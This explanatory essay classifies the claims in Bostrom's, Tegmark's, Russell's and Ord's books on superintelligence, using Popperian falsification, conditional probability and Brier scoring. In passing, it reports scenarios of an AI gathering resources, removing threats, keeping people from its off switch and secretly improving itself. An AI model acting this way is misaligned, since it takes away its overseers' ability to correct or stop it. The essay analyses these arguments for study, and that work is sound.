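# What kinds of claims the superintelligence books make, and which of them evidence could refute

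## What are the four books, and why does the type of a claim matter?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It was the first of four books that brought the risk from such machines to general readers. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* followed in 2017, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020.

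The books make several types of claims. Some are only about what could exist, others are about what tends to happen or what would follow if somebody built a superintelligent machine, and a few give a date or a probability. Evidence bears on each type differently, but readers often take the books for one long prediction that AI will end badly.

### The books and their authors

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. The book is dense but became a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. Bostrom wanted to understand the challenge that superintelligence would present and how people might best respond. He starts with a comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas because humans have a modest advantage in general intelligence. Human fate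 might depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. His central argument has three steps. The first superintelligence might gain a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). And almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats (the instrumental convergence thesis). Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, meaning roughly what to expect if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He immediately grants that the reasoning has loose ends, and he spends much of the rest of the book on the control problem, which is how to control what such a machine does.

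Bostrom is unusually frank about how much of his book may be mistaken. In the preface he writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI is close, or that anyone can predict precisely when one will come, though he thinks one is somewhat likely this century. The first couple of chapters deal with timing, and most of the book is about what happens afterwards. Early in the first chapter, he says he puts little weight on economic growth curves. He also writes that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," and expects that he has missed critically important considerations, which could invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He still prefers his view to the alternatives, including what he calls the null hypothesis, that people can reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being.

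An author risks little by making a blanket admission like this, because it does not identify which points are wrong. The small hedges are more useful. Bostrom says he placed every "might", "probably" and "very likely" deliberately, so a critic may hold him to the exact strength of each sentence, but to nothing stronger.

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. His book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) invites general readers to discuss what happens once machines outsmart people at all tasks. In an interview about the book, he complains that very few scientists talk seriously about this (Future of Life Institute, *Transcript*, 2017). The title refers to life that can redesign both its hardware and its software. Humans can redesign only their software, by learning,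 and bacteria can redesign neither within a lifetime. The book opens with a story about a company team whose AI, Prometheus, improves itself in secret. Tegmark then argues that intelligence brings control (people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger), that the danger lies in a competent machine whose goals conflict with human ones, and that safety research should start early because it may take decades.

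Tegmark writes that "we have no idea what will happen" if humanity succeeds in building human-level AI. At a conference his institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the median guess among AI researchers for when it would arrive was 2055, and some guessed hundreds of years or more. At a follow-up meeting two years later, the median was 2047. Tegmark describes twelve scenarios for what could follow, from a libertarian utopia to human extinction, without ranking them by probability. He considers "what will happen?" a trick question, since people will shape the answer, and would rather ask what should happen. A good part of *Life 3.0* is therefore about values, and no observation could refute that part.

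Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is the only one of the four who had spent a career in AI research, and he co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Human Compatible*, he criticizes the usual way of building AI, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, and the more capable the machine, the more damage an omission can do. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain by design about the human preferences they have to satisfy. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't meet the objective while it is off. If the machine is instead unsure whether its plan is what people want, somebody reaching for the switch is evidence that the plan is bad, which gives the machine a reason to leave the switch alone.

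Russell's claim about the danger is conditional. He says that if the necessary breakthroughs occur, people will have created entities far more powerful than themselves. He identifies the breakthroughs that are still missing, and he thinks people can avoid a conflict with machines if they rethink AI from the ground up. His first chapter is titled "If We Succeed" and his last "Problem Solved?" Five years earlier, he had told Tegmark much the same thing. He said that human-level AI was a real possibility this century and that he was hopeful, but that nothing guaranteed a good outcome.

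Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. AI is one of many dangers the book covers, alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics. Ord wants to persuade readers that protecting humanity's long-term potential is among the most important tasks of the age. He argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has exceeded its wisdom since the first nuclear weapons, and that the danger will stay high until the two are back in balance. On AI he relies largely on Bostrom's and Russell's reasoning, but he adds an estimate of the risk. He gives a chance of about one in ten that AI whose goals conflict with human ones causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, the largest figure in his table of risks. He also warns that his estimates are meant to be right only to the order of magnitude and could easily be three times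 too high or too low.

Agreement among the four books deserves less weight than it might seem to. Bostrom thanks Ord, Russell and Tegmark in his acknowledgements, Tegmark thanks Ord, and all four attended the Puerto Rico conference. When two of the books make the same claim, it probably came from the same conversations.

### The vocabulary

By Bostrom's definition, a machine is superintelligent only if it is far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought, such as running a company, designing an aircraft, comforting a friend or winning an election. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and the chess program Deep Fritz, Bostrom's own example, beats nearly everyone at chess, but neither is a superintelligence because each is good at only one thing.

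Human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is a lower standard than superintelligence. The term comes from expert surveys that Bostrom reports, and it means a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The wording is loose, since a typical human can't perform surgery; presumably the comparison is with a typical member of the profession. Tegmark prefers "artificial general intelligence", which he defines as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. A program that matched people at every desk job but couldn't do plumbing might meet Tegmark's definition but not the definition of HLMI, depending on how many professions require manual work.

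An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed no one. Bostrom's wording differs slightly, in that he refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines replaced humanity and went on to flourish, as in one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, humans would be extinct but intelligent life from Earth would survive. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition used, so evidence about machines cannot settle it.

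A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. A commuter runs for a train to keep a job, and keeps the job to pay the rent. These are instrumental goals, and they eventually lead to something the commuter wants for its own sake, such as a life with the children. A machine's final goal could be far stranger. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Saying that a machine has a goal does not imply that it has feelings. Tegmark says a thing has a goal if the effect of its behavior explains that behavior better than the cause does, so a heat-seeking missile has a goal.

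### One sentence in four forms

Disempowering humanity means permanently taking away its ability to decide its own future. People who say "a superintelligent machine will disempower humanity" may mean any of four things.

| Type of claim | The sentence in that form | What a believer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility thesis | A superintelligent machine could disempower humanity. | It can happen, though it may be wildly unlikely. |
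| Tendency claim | Superintelligent machines disempower humanity unless something prevents it. | It is what to expect by default, though people may manage to prevent it every time. |
| Conditional claim | If anyone builds a superintelligent machine, it will disempower humanity. | Building one is enough to bring it about, though perhaps nobody ever will. |
| Unconditional forecast | A superintelligent machine will have disempowered humanity by the end of 2070. | It will happen, and by that date. |

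A forecast usually comes with a probability and often with a standing condition, an assumption on which the whole forecast depends. For instance, the experts in the surveys Bostrom reports gave their dates for HLMI assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption".

Bostrom makes three types of claim within a page of his preface. He states a possibility when he says that a superintelligence "could become very powerful". He states a conditional when he says that an unfriendly one, once it exists, "would prevent us from replacing it". He also makes a vague forecast that a breakthrough is somewhat likely this century. A reader who treats these as a single claim will wrongly conclude that Bostrom predicted a machine takeover before 2100.

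The difference also matters when calculating a forecast. The probability that a superintelligent machine disempowers humanity by 2070 is the probability that someone builds one by then, multiplied by the probability that it disempowers humanity by then if someone does. Suppose one person puts the first at 50 percent and the second at 20 percent, which gives a forecast of 10 percent. Another person puts the first at 10 percent and the second at 80 percent, which gives 8 percent. The second person thinks the machine would be far more dangerous but has a slightly lower forecast. If the two argued only about the final figure, they would miss their disagreements about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

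Real disputes have gone wrong in this way. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) describes a series of opinion pieces that tried to debunk Elon Musk's and Bill Gates's worries by pointing to the limits of the AI of the day. Those limits are evidence against a forecast that superintelligence is near, which Bostrom had not made. As Brundage reads him, Bostrom thinks highly capable AI may be decades or more away, but keeping it safe is hard enough to justify starting the research now. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was also talking about timing when he said that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark, who knows Ng, reports that Ng cares about AI safety but expects advanced systems later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did make a forecast. In December 2014 he told Tegmark he was 100 percent sure that human-level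 AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and he kept to that figure when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99 percent.

All four authors finished their books before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so none of them could fit a claim to the language models that came after. That makes the later evidence a fairer test than the examples in the books, which the authors were free to choose. *Book Review* (2026), a personal blog post from April 2026, applies this test to Bostrom's claim that anyone who built an AI with an adult's grasp of natural language would in all likelihood already have general human-level AI, or be a very short step from it. The reviewer thinks the claim is slightly off, because computers can now mostly interpret language but neither general intelligence nor faster science has followed. The remark about science was soon out of date, as AI systems had solved several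 famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026. Bostrom's claim is also a conditional, so a critic has to show first that AI has an adult's grasp of language, and the reviewer concedes that one can quibble over what "understand" means. A critic also has to say how many years a very short step may take, and Bostrom gave no figure.

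## What would count against each type of claim?

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no bird could refute the claim that a green swan might exist somewhere. Differences like this are easier to see in examples about swans, snow and mice than in arguments about the end of the world.

### Universal claims, existence claims and possibility

People only observe particular things, so observation can show that a universal claim is false but never that it is true. Years of seeing only white swans can't prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan contradicts the claim. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying.

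For existence claims, the asymmetry is reversed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, one unicorn would verify "unicorns exist", but failing to see one in one place doesn't rule out one elsewhere. An existence claim can be refuted if it is limited to a particular place and time. For example, we could refute "there is a unicorn in this stable now" by looking inside and finding none.

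The claim that something exists and the claim that it doesn't contradict each other, so refuting one verifies the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". A working perpetual motion machine would refute the law and verify that such machines exist.

A possibility thesis is weaker than an existence claim, and one case is enough to establish it. On May 6, 1954, Roger Bannister ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds, which showed that a human being could run a mile in under four minutes. The failed attempts before his had not refuted that possibility. Similarly, searching the whole universe from beginning to end and finding no unicorn would refute "unicorns exist" but not "unicorns could exist".

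Argument can sometimes refute a possibility thesis when observation can't. One way is to derive a contradiction from the thesis. For example, if there were a largest prime number, multiplying together all the primes up to it and adding one would give a number that none of them divides. That number must have a prime factor, so there must be a larger prime. The other way is to show that the thesis conflicts with a physical law. An engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without building it, because the machine would violate conservation of energy. Such an argument is only as secure as the law it relies on, and on Popper's account a law has at best survived its tests so far. There is very little reason to doubt conservation of energy, but an argument that relies on a rule of thumb may be much less secure.

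"Could" also has several meanings. Running a mile in a millionth of a second would mean moving faster than light, which physics forbids. Running one in ten seconds would break no law of physics, but human legs can't move that fast. In 1953 nobody had yet run a mile in under four minutes, though it was humanly possible. Showing that something is beyond present technique doesn't settle whether physics allows it, so a critic and an author need to agree on which meaning of "could" they are arguing about.

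### Exceptions to a tendency

Linguists call a sentence like "ravens are black" a generic, meaning that it generalizes about a kind without stating how many members have the property. An exception doesn't refute a generic, so "ravens are black" is true even though some ravens are albinos. A count may not refute it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives several examples. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and they reject "humans are right-handed", although more than ninety percent of humans are. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although every duck that lays eggs is female. Linguists and philosophers still disagree about what makes a generic true.

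Tendency claims in the sciences often come with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Economists hold that, other things being equal, an increase in demand for a good raises its price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma about such claims. If the law is read as having no exceptions, it is false, because a government may freeze the price. If it is read as holding only when nothing interferes, it may be empty, because whenever the price fails to rise, an economist can conclude that something interfered. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues instead that an important class of these supposed laws are really generics, which philosophers have treated as *ceteris paribus* laws by historical accident. That would explain why scientists tolerate the exceptions, but it wouldn't settle which observations should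 count against a law.

The philosopher Marc Lange illustrates how a qualifying clause can leave a claim with no content. A woman says she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she mentions another exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March." Her listeners soon realize that she hasn't committed herself to anything. "Unless something counteracts it" can have the same effect if the author decides what the "something" was after seeing the result.

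A claim that holds only "if nothing interferes" can be made testable by naming the counteracting causes beforehand. For example, planets move in ellipses provided that no sizable force other than the sun's pull acts on them. An astronomer can look for other sizable forces, and if there are none, a planet on some other path is evidence against the claim. The claim "birds can fly, if nothing interferes" is much harder to fix, because nobody can list all the exceptions. They include birds with broken wings, birds with oil on their feathers, and flightless species such as penguins.

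For cases where the list has no end, philosophers have proposed weaker requirements. On Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey's account, anyone who adds the clause promises that every exception has an explanation, supported by evidence other than the exception itself. If the only sign that a bird is sick is that it won't fly, that promise is broken. John Earman and John Roberts showed that this requirement is still too weak. The claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity would meet it. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, with plenty of independent evidence, and the same goes for every other ball that fails to conduct. But being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity, so a further requirement is needed, that the supposed cause makes a difference.

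Lange's own answer relies on the training that members of a field share. Economists know which disturbances are frequent and large enough to matter, so they needn't list a comet that destroys all life on Earth among the exceptions to the law of supply. This seems right for an old field with many past cases. In a field with few cases or none, people lack this shared knowledge, so an author has to write the exceptions down.

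A comparison avoids much of the trouble. "Other things being equal, alcohol makes a driver more likely to crash" compares drunk drivers with sober ones. A researcher can divide volunteers at random, give one group alcohol and test everybody in a driving simulator. Because the division is random, the groups should be roughly alike in everything else, including causes that nobody has thought of. One drunk volunteer who drives perfectly doesn't count against the claim, but it is strong evidence against it if the drunk group as a whole crashes no more often than the sober one. Even in a randomized experiment, the researcher may have changed more than intended. For example, a new teaching method can beat an old one in a trial merely because its novelty excites the teachers.

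### Three readings of "if"

A universal claim is a kind of conditional, since "all swans are white" means that if a bird is a swan, it is white. Conditionals about single events are harder to judge. When someone says "if you touch that wire, you will get a shock" and nobody touches the wire, it is hard to tell whether the warning was true.

In logic textbooks, "if A, then B" is a material conditional, which is true unless A is true and B is false. On this reading, the warning was true just because nobody touched the wire, and "if you touch that wire, you will turn into a frog" was true for the same reason.

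This causes few problems in mathematics, but it makes any conditional about ordinary events highly probable if its antecedent is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone who is 90 percent sure that Sue won't get a job offer and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she would decline one. The material conditional "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline" is true if there is no offer (90 percent) or if there is an offer and she declines it (10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent). Its probability is therefore 91 percent, but someone who expects Sue to accept an offer would reject the conditional.

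The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people judge a conditional by supposing that A is true and then asking how likely B is. In symbols, the result is the conditional probability of B given A:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For Sue this is 1 percent divided by 10 percent, or 10 percent, as it should be. The two readings are related as follows:

P(material conditional) = P(not A) + P(A) × P(B given A)

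The term P(not A) causes the trouble. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of snow tonight, and a 20 percent chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. The material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent. If the chance of snow then falls to 25 percent, the probability of the material conditional rises to 80 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the road. The conditional probability is still 20 percent. So on Ramsey's reading, an argument that A is unlikely gives no reason to accept or reject "if A, then B".

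Gamblers have a convention that matches Ramsey's reading. A bet on B conditional on A is void if A doesn't happen, and the bettor gets the stake back.

| What happens | Material conditional | Conditional probability | Conditional bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens, and so does B | True | Evidence for a high value | Wins |
| A happens without B | False | Evidence for a low value | Loses |
| A doesn't happen | True | No direct test | Void |

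The fair price of such a bet is the conditional probability. Suppose half the balls in a bag are red and 80 percent of the red ones have a black spot. A ticket pays $1 if the drawn ball is red and spotted, pays nothing if it is red and plain, and refunds its price if the ball isn't red. If the ticket costs 80 cents, its average return is 0.4 × $1 + 0.1 × $0 + 0.5 × $0.80, or 80 cents.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a full theory of "if", and every proposed theory has trouble with sentences that combine several "if" statements. But for weighing evidence, the betting convention is clearly better than the textbook rule, under which an author would get credit for any "if" claim whose condition never came true.

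Evidence about how a thing works can bear on a conditional before its antecedent comes true, even if a bet on the conditional would be void. An electrician can test the wire with a meter, and if the wire is dead, that counts heavily against the warning even though nobody has touched it.

Such evidence may not apply when the conditions change. A match can be very likely to light if somebody strikes it, but very unlikely to light if somebody dips it in water first. Seeing a thousand dry matches light is therefore poor evidence about wet ones. Anyone who uses evidence for "if A, then B" to support "if A and C, then B" needs a separate argument that C makes no difference.

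### What a forecast needs, and how to score it

A forecast of rain that gives no place or date can't be proved wrong. Popper says that "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" isn't an empirical statement because no weather could contradict it, whereas "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would contradict it. A usable forecast needs an event defined clearly enough that two people would agree on whether it happened, a date by which it must happen, and a probability.

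A single outcome rarely refutes a forecast that gives a probability. Rain on a day with a 10 percent chance of it shows very little about the forecaster, because it should rain on about one in ten such days. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or 100 percent can be refuted outright by what happens, such as Rodney Brooks's 100 percent forecast about human-level AI.

Weather forecasters met this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarks that people had been arguing for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts, largely because they couldn't agree on a scale of goodness. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and the scale that now carries his name is simple. In its usual form for a yes-or-no event, the score is

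(p − outcome)²

where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, another gives 90 percent, and the day stays dry. The first scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the second scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If it had rained, they would have swapped scores. Someone who says 50 percent every day always scores 0.25.

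Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe, because exaggerating never improves their average score in the long run. If it rains on exactly one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10 percent every day scores 0.01 on nine days and 0.81 on the tenth, an average of 0.09. One who rounds down to zero scores 0 on nine days and 1 on the tenth, a slightly worse average of 0.10.

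The score has two weaknesses that matter for rare disasters. It barely separates a forecast of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, though the first is a hundred times higher, because both score almost zero if the disaster doesn't happen and almost one if it does. It also works best as an average over many forecasts, and someone who makes a single prediction about the year 2100 will get only one score, probably after they have died. Until then, the best available check is how the same forecaster or method has scored on questions that resolve sooner.

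A standing condition works like the "if" in a conditional bet. If an economist forecasts next year's growth "barring war" and war breaks out, the forecast is void, whatever growth turns out to be. The economist should say beforehand what counts as a war.

Popper doubted that anyone could make long-range forecasts about society. He argued that natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, Y will take place". Astronomers can predict the next eclipse unconditionally only because they also know the present positions of the sun, moon and Earth, and because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. His last argument is that history depends partly on future discoveries, and nobody can know now what people will only discover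 later. This means a forecaster can't describe a discovery in full before anyone has made it, but it doesn't rule out giving odds that somebody will make it by a certain year, and those odds are enough for a forecast.

### Refuting and disconfirming

Evidence refutes a claim if it shows that the claim is false, and disconfirms it if it makes the claim less probable. Most evidence against a claim only disconfirms it. How much the probability changes depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

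Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a mouse is living in her kitchen, and she sets a trap. If there is a mouse, the trap has a 60 percent chance of catching it on any one night, and so a 40 percent chance of staying empty. If there is no mouse, the trap is certain to stay empty. In the morning it is empty. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 1, or 0.4. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, that there is a mouse.

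A second empty night lowers the odds to 0.16 to 1, a probability of about 14 percent, and a third lowers the probability to about 6 percent. No number of empty nights takes it to zero. This arithmetic assumes that every night is a fresh chance to catch the mouse. If this particular mouse has learned to avoid traps, the later nights are much weaker evidence. An existence claim can thus lose nearly all its support without anyone refuting it, although a mouse in the trap would verify this one at once.

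Silence is weaker evidence than an empty trap. If she sleeps two floors up with the door shut, she would hear nothing on 95 percent of nights even if there were a mouse, so one quiet night lowers her estimate of the chance of a mouse only from 50 percent to about 49. The fact that nothing has happened so far counts against a claim only to the extent that something should have happened by now if the claim were true.

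The calculation also shows why two opposite results can't both support a claim. If a full trap makes a mouse more likely, an empty one must make it less likely. Popper complained that psychoanalysts treated opposite results as support. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another jumped in to save a child, a Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of an unacceptable urge into something admirable. If the theory makes both acts equally likely, observing one of them is no evidence for it. Popper therefore wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

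Popper would have rejected the mouse trap calculation as a model for science, because he denied that evidence ever makes a theory more probable. He thought that passing severe tests shows only that a theory has survived them so far. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, then, anyone should trust a well-tested theory's predictions more than those of an untested theory that fits the same past observations. That question is hard to answer without appealing to probability. A reader can still accept Popper's point about the black swan, which doesn't depend on his view of probability.

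### Claims without a test, and what they are worth

"Unfalsifiable" may mean that no observation could ever conflict with a claim, as with "it will rain or it won't." It may also mean that nobody has found a test yet. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes around the sun, his theory gave no prediction that could have shown it to be false, and astronomers worked out ways to test it only later. A forecast for 2100 is untestable today only because the date hasn't arrived.

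A claim can also stop being testable. Popper thought this had happened to Marxism. Marxists had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, he argued, they blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying who had done what, or what people should now expect instead. Defenders of Marx dispute this history. People who call arguments about AI risk unfalsifiable could mean any of these situations, and the charge is serious only in some of them.

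Critics can be too quick to call a theory unfalsifiable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that psychoanalysis was testable and that the evidence for it was bad. He complained that Popper had made up the story of the drowning child instead of using one of Freud's case histories. Freud had written in 1895 that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his theory of anxiety.

The best-known objection to using falsifiability as a measure of a claim's worth is that nobody tests a claim on its own, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in another assumption. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune there. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations,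 later proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury was also off its predicted path. This proposal looked as reasonable as the first before the searches, but nobody ever found the planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Popper's rule is that a rescue is legitimate if it leads to new predictions that could fail. Proposing each of the two planets met that rule, and so does blaming the oven, if the cook then checks it with a thermometer. His former student Imre Lakatos objected that if the observer in Berlin had seen nothing, astronomers would hardly have given up Newton's theory. They would have blamed the atmosphere, or supposed that something was hiding the planet. Lakatos concluded that no single observation overturns a major theory, and Popper too allowed that in practice one conflicting result isn't enough. A refutation is only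 as certain as the other assumptions behind the test, so most so-called refutations of large theories are strong evidence against them rather than disproofs.

The other main objection is that some unfalsifiable claims are true and useful. "Some germ causes cholera" was true and well worth investigating, but because it claims only that such a germ exists, years of failure to find one would not have refuted it. Popper would have agreed with the objection. He offered falsifiability as a way to distinguish empirical science, never as a test of meaning, and he called the contrary story "a sheer myth". He also credited speculation about atoms with having helped science long before anyone could test it. A falsifiable claim can also be worthless, as "the moon will turn green on Tuesday" is. Whether observation could refute a claim is therefore a separate question from whether the claim is true or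 deserves attention.

### How to classify a sentence

Suppose a local newspaper prints the sentence "Cutting the number 12 bus will kill Main Street."

1. If the sentence makes more than one claim, split it and classify each part separately.
2. Look for an "if", including a hidden one. "Cutting the bus" here means "if the city cuts the bus", so the sentence is a conditional. Until the city does so, nothing that happens on Main Street can settle it, though the experience of other towns may be evidence.
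3. Look at the rest. If the author means only that something can happen, it is a possibility thesis. Ask whether "can" refers to logic, to physics or to what people can do at present.
4. If the author means that it usually happens, or happens unless something prevents it, it is a tendency claim. Ask for a list of the things that might prevent it.
5. If the author means that it will happen, it is a forecast, or a conditional forecast where there is an "if". Ask for the event, the date, the probability and any standing condition.
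6. Before looking at the evidence, write down an observation that would count against the claim, and estimate how probable it is if the claim is true and if it is false.

The verb is only a rough guide to the type of claim. "Oil will float on water" contains "will" but is a general claim about oil, and someone who says a dog can bite is probably warning that it does. When the type is unclear, a reader can ask what the author would accept as a counterexample.

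After some questioning, the newspaper's writer might settle on the forecast that if the city cuts the number 12 bus this year, there is a 70 percent chance that at least ten of the forty shops on Main Street will have closed two years later. The writer's Brier score would then be 0.09 if ten or more close and 0.49 if fewer do. If the city doesn't cut the bus this year, the forecast can't be scored.

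## Could evidence refute the claims about what is possible?

Two of the claims the books rely on are about what is possible. One is that a machine could exceed human intelligence. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Building a superintelligent machine would verify the first claim. The orthogonality thesis is harder to verify because it covers a vast number of combinations of intelligence and goal, and one example verifies only one combination. Failed attempts to build such machines would not refute either claim, so critics have mostly had to attack them by argument.

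### Can a machine exceed human intelligence?

Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, argues that machine intelligence is possible by comparing computation to waves. A physicist can calculate how a sound fades with distance, or bends as it passes through a doorway, without knowing what air consists of, because the only property of the air in the equation is the speed of the wave, about 300 meters per second. Computation is similarly independent of its material. Alan Turing proved that many different machines can perform exactly the same computations, and engineers have repeatedly replaced the hardware inside computers without changing the software. If intelligence is a kind of computation, it doesn't need flesh or carbon atoms. *Life 3.0* concludes that there is "no fundamental reason" why machines can't one day be at least as intelligent as people, in a passage that Impett quotes in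 *Prometheus Wired*.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Tegmark presents the view that intelligence is ultimately about information and computation as the conventional wisdom among AI researchers, which doesn't prove it. Turing's result also doesn't cover speed. A computer might be able to reproduce everything a brain computes but take longer than the age of the universe to do it. The step from matching people to exceeding them is easier to support. If a machine can match one person, a faster version, or a thousand copies working together, would presumably outdo that person at many tasks.

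In a line from *Superintelligence* that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom says we know that blind evolution can produce human-level intelligence because it has done so at least once. The roboticist Hans Moravec draws a bolder conclusion. He compares AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did, and expects engineers to succeed soon.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why "in short order" doesn't follow. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take such luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so its evolution on Earth may be very weak evidence about how hard it was. How weak depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. They still think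 evolution should raise people's confidence that human-level AI is feasible, because the biological record rules out many of the ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

They also estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the process. Simulating about 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The K computer in Japan, the fastest in the world at the time, performed 10^16. At the recent rate of improvement, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computers would almost reach the bottom of that range after another century. Engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

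These figures concern how hard it would be to build human-level AI by one particular method, so they don't affect the possibility claim. Even proof that evolution had been extremely lucky on Earth wouldn't affect it, because evolution would still have produced human-level intelligence.

To refute the claim, a critic would need to find a law of nature that rules it out or a contradiction in it. The discovery of a brain process that no machine could carry out or imitate would defeat Tegmark's argument, though a machine might still reach the same performance in some other way. A physical limit on intelligence at about the human level would refute the claim. Some limits must exist, since no signal can travel faster than light, but light is about three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so that limit leaves plenty of room above the human level.

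A blog post, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), suggests that some human abilities conflict with others. People can exchange information only slowly, and emotional intelligence may be a result of this. If so, it may be impossible to give a machine emotional intelligence without also making it communicate slowly, and then no machine could beat people at everything at once. This argument could refute the claim that superintelligence is possible, but only with the further premise that a machine without this limitation couldn't match people at emotional tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine would only have to comfort a friend better than people do, by whatever means. A machine with fast connections might still be able to model someone who communicates slowly.

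A more recent objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no system, however intelligent, can predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has the data. The same is true of much of what happens in markets, societies and the weather. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could be nearly omniscient. But people lack the data too, and a superintelligence only has to do much better than people. The objection would refute the claim that superintelligence is possible only if people were already close to the limit in many fields, which Heylighen doesn't show.

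### What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, on which each point is a possible agent. He calls the axes "orthogonal", meaning that possible agents can vary freely along both.

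Bostrom includes the words "more or less" because he knows of exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold very complex motivations, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that he is claiming logical possibility, and that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. Earlier in the paper he says it would be easier to build an AI that only counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which the thesis doesn't support.

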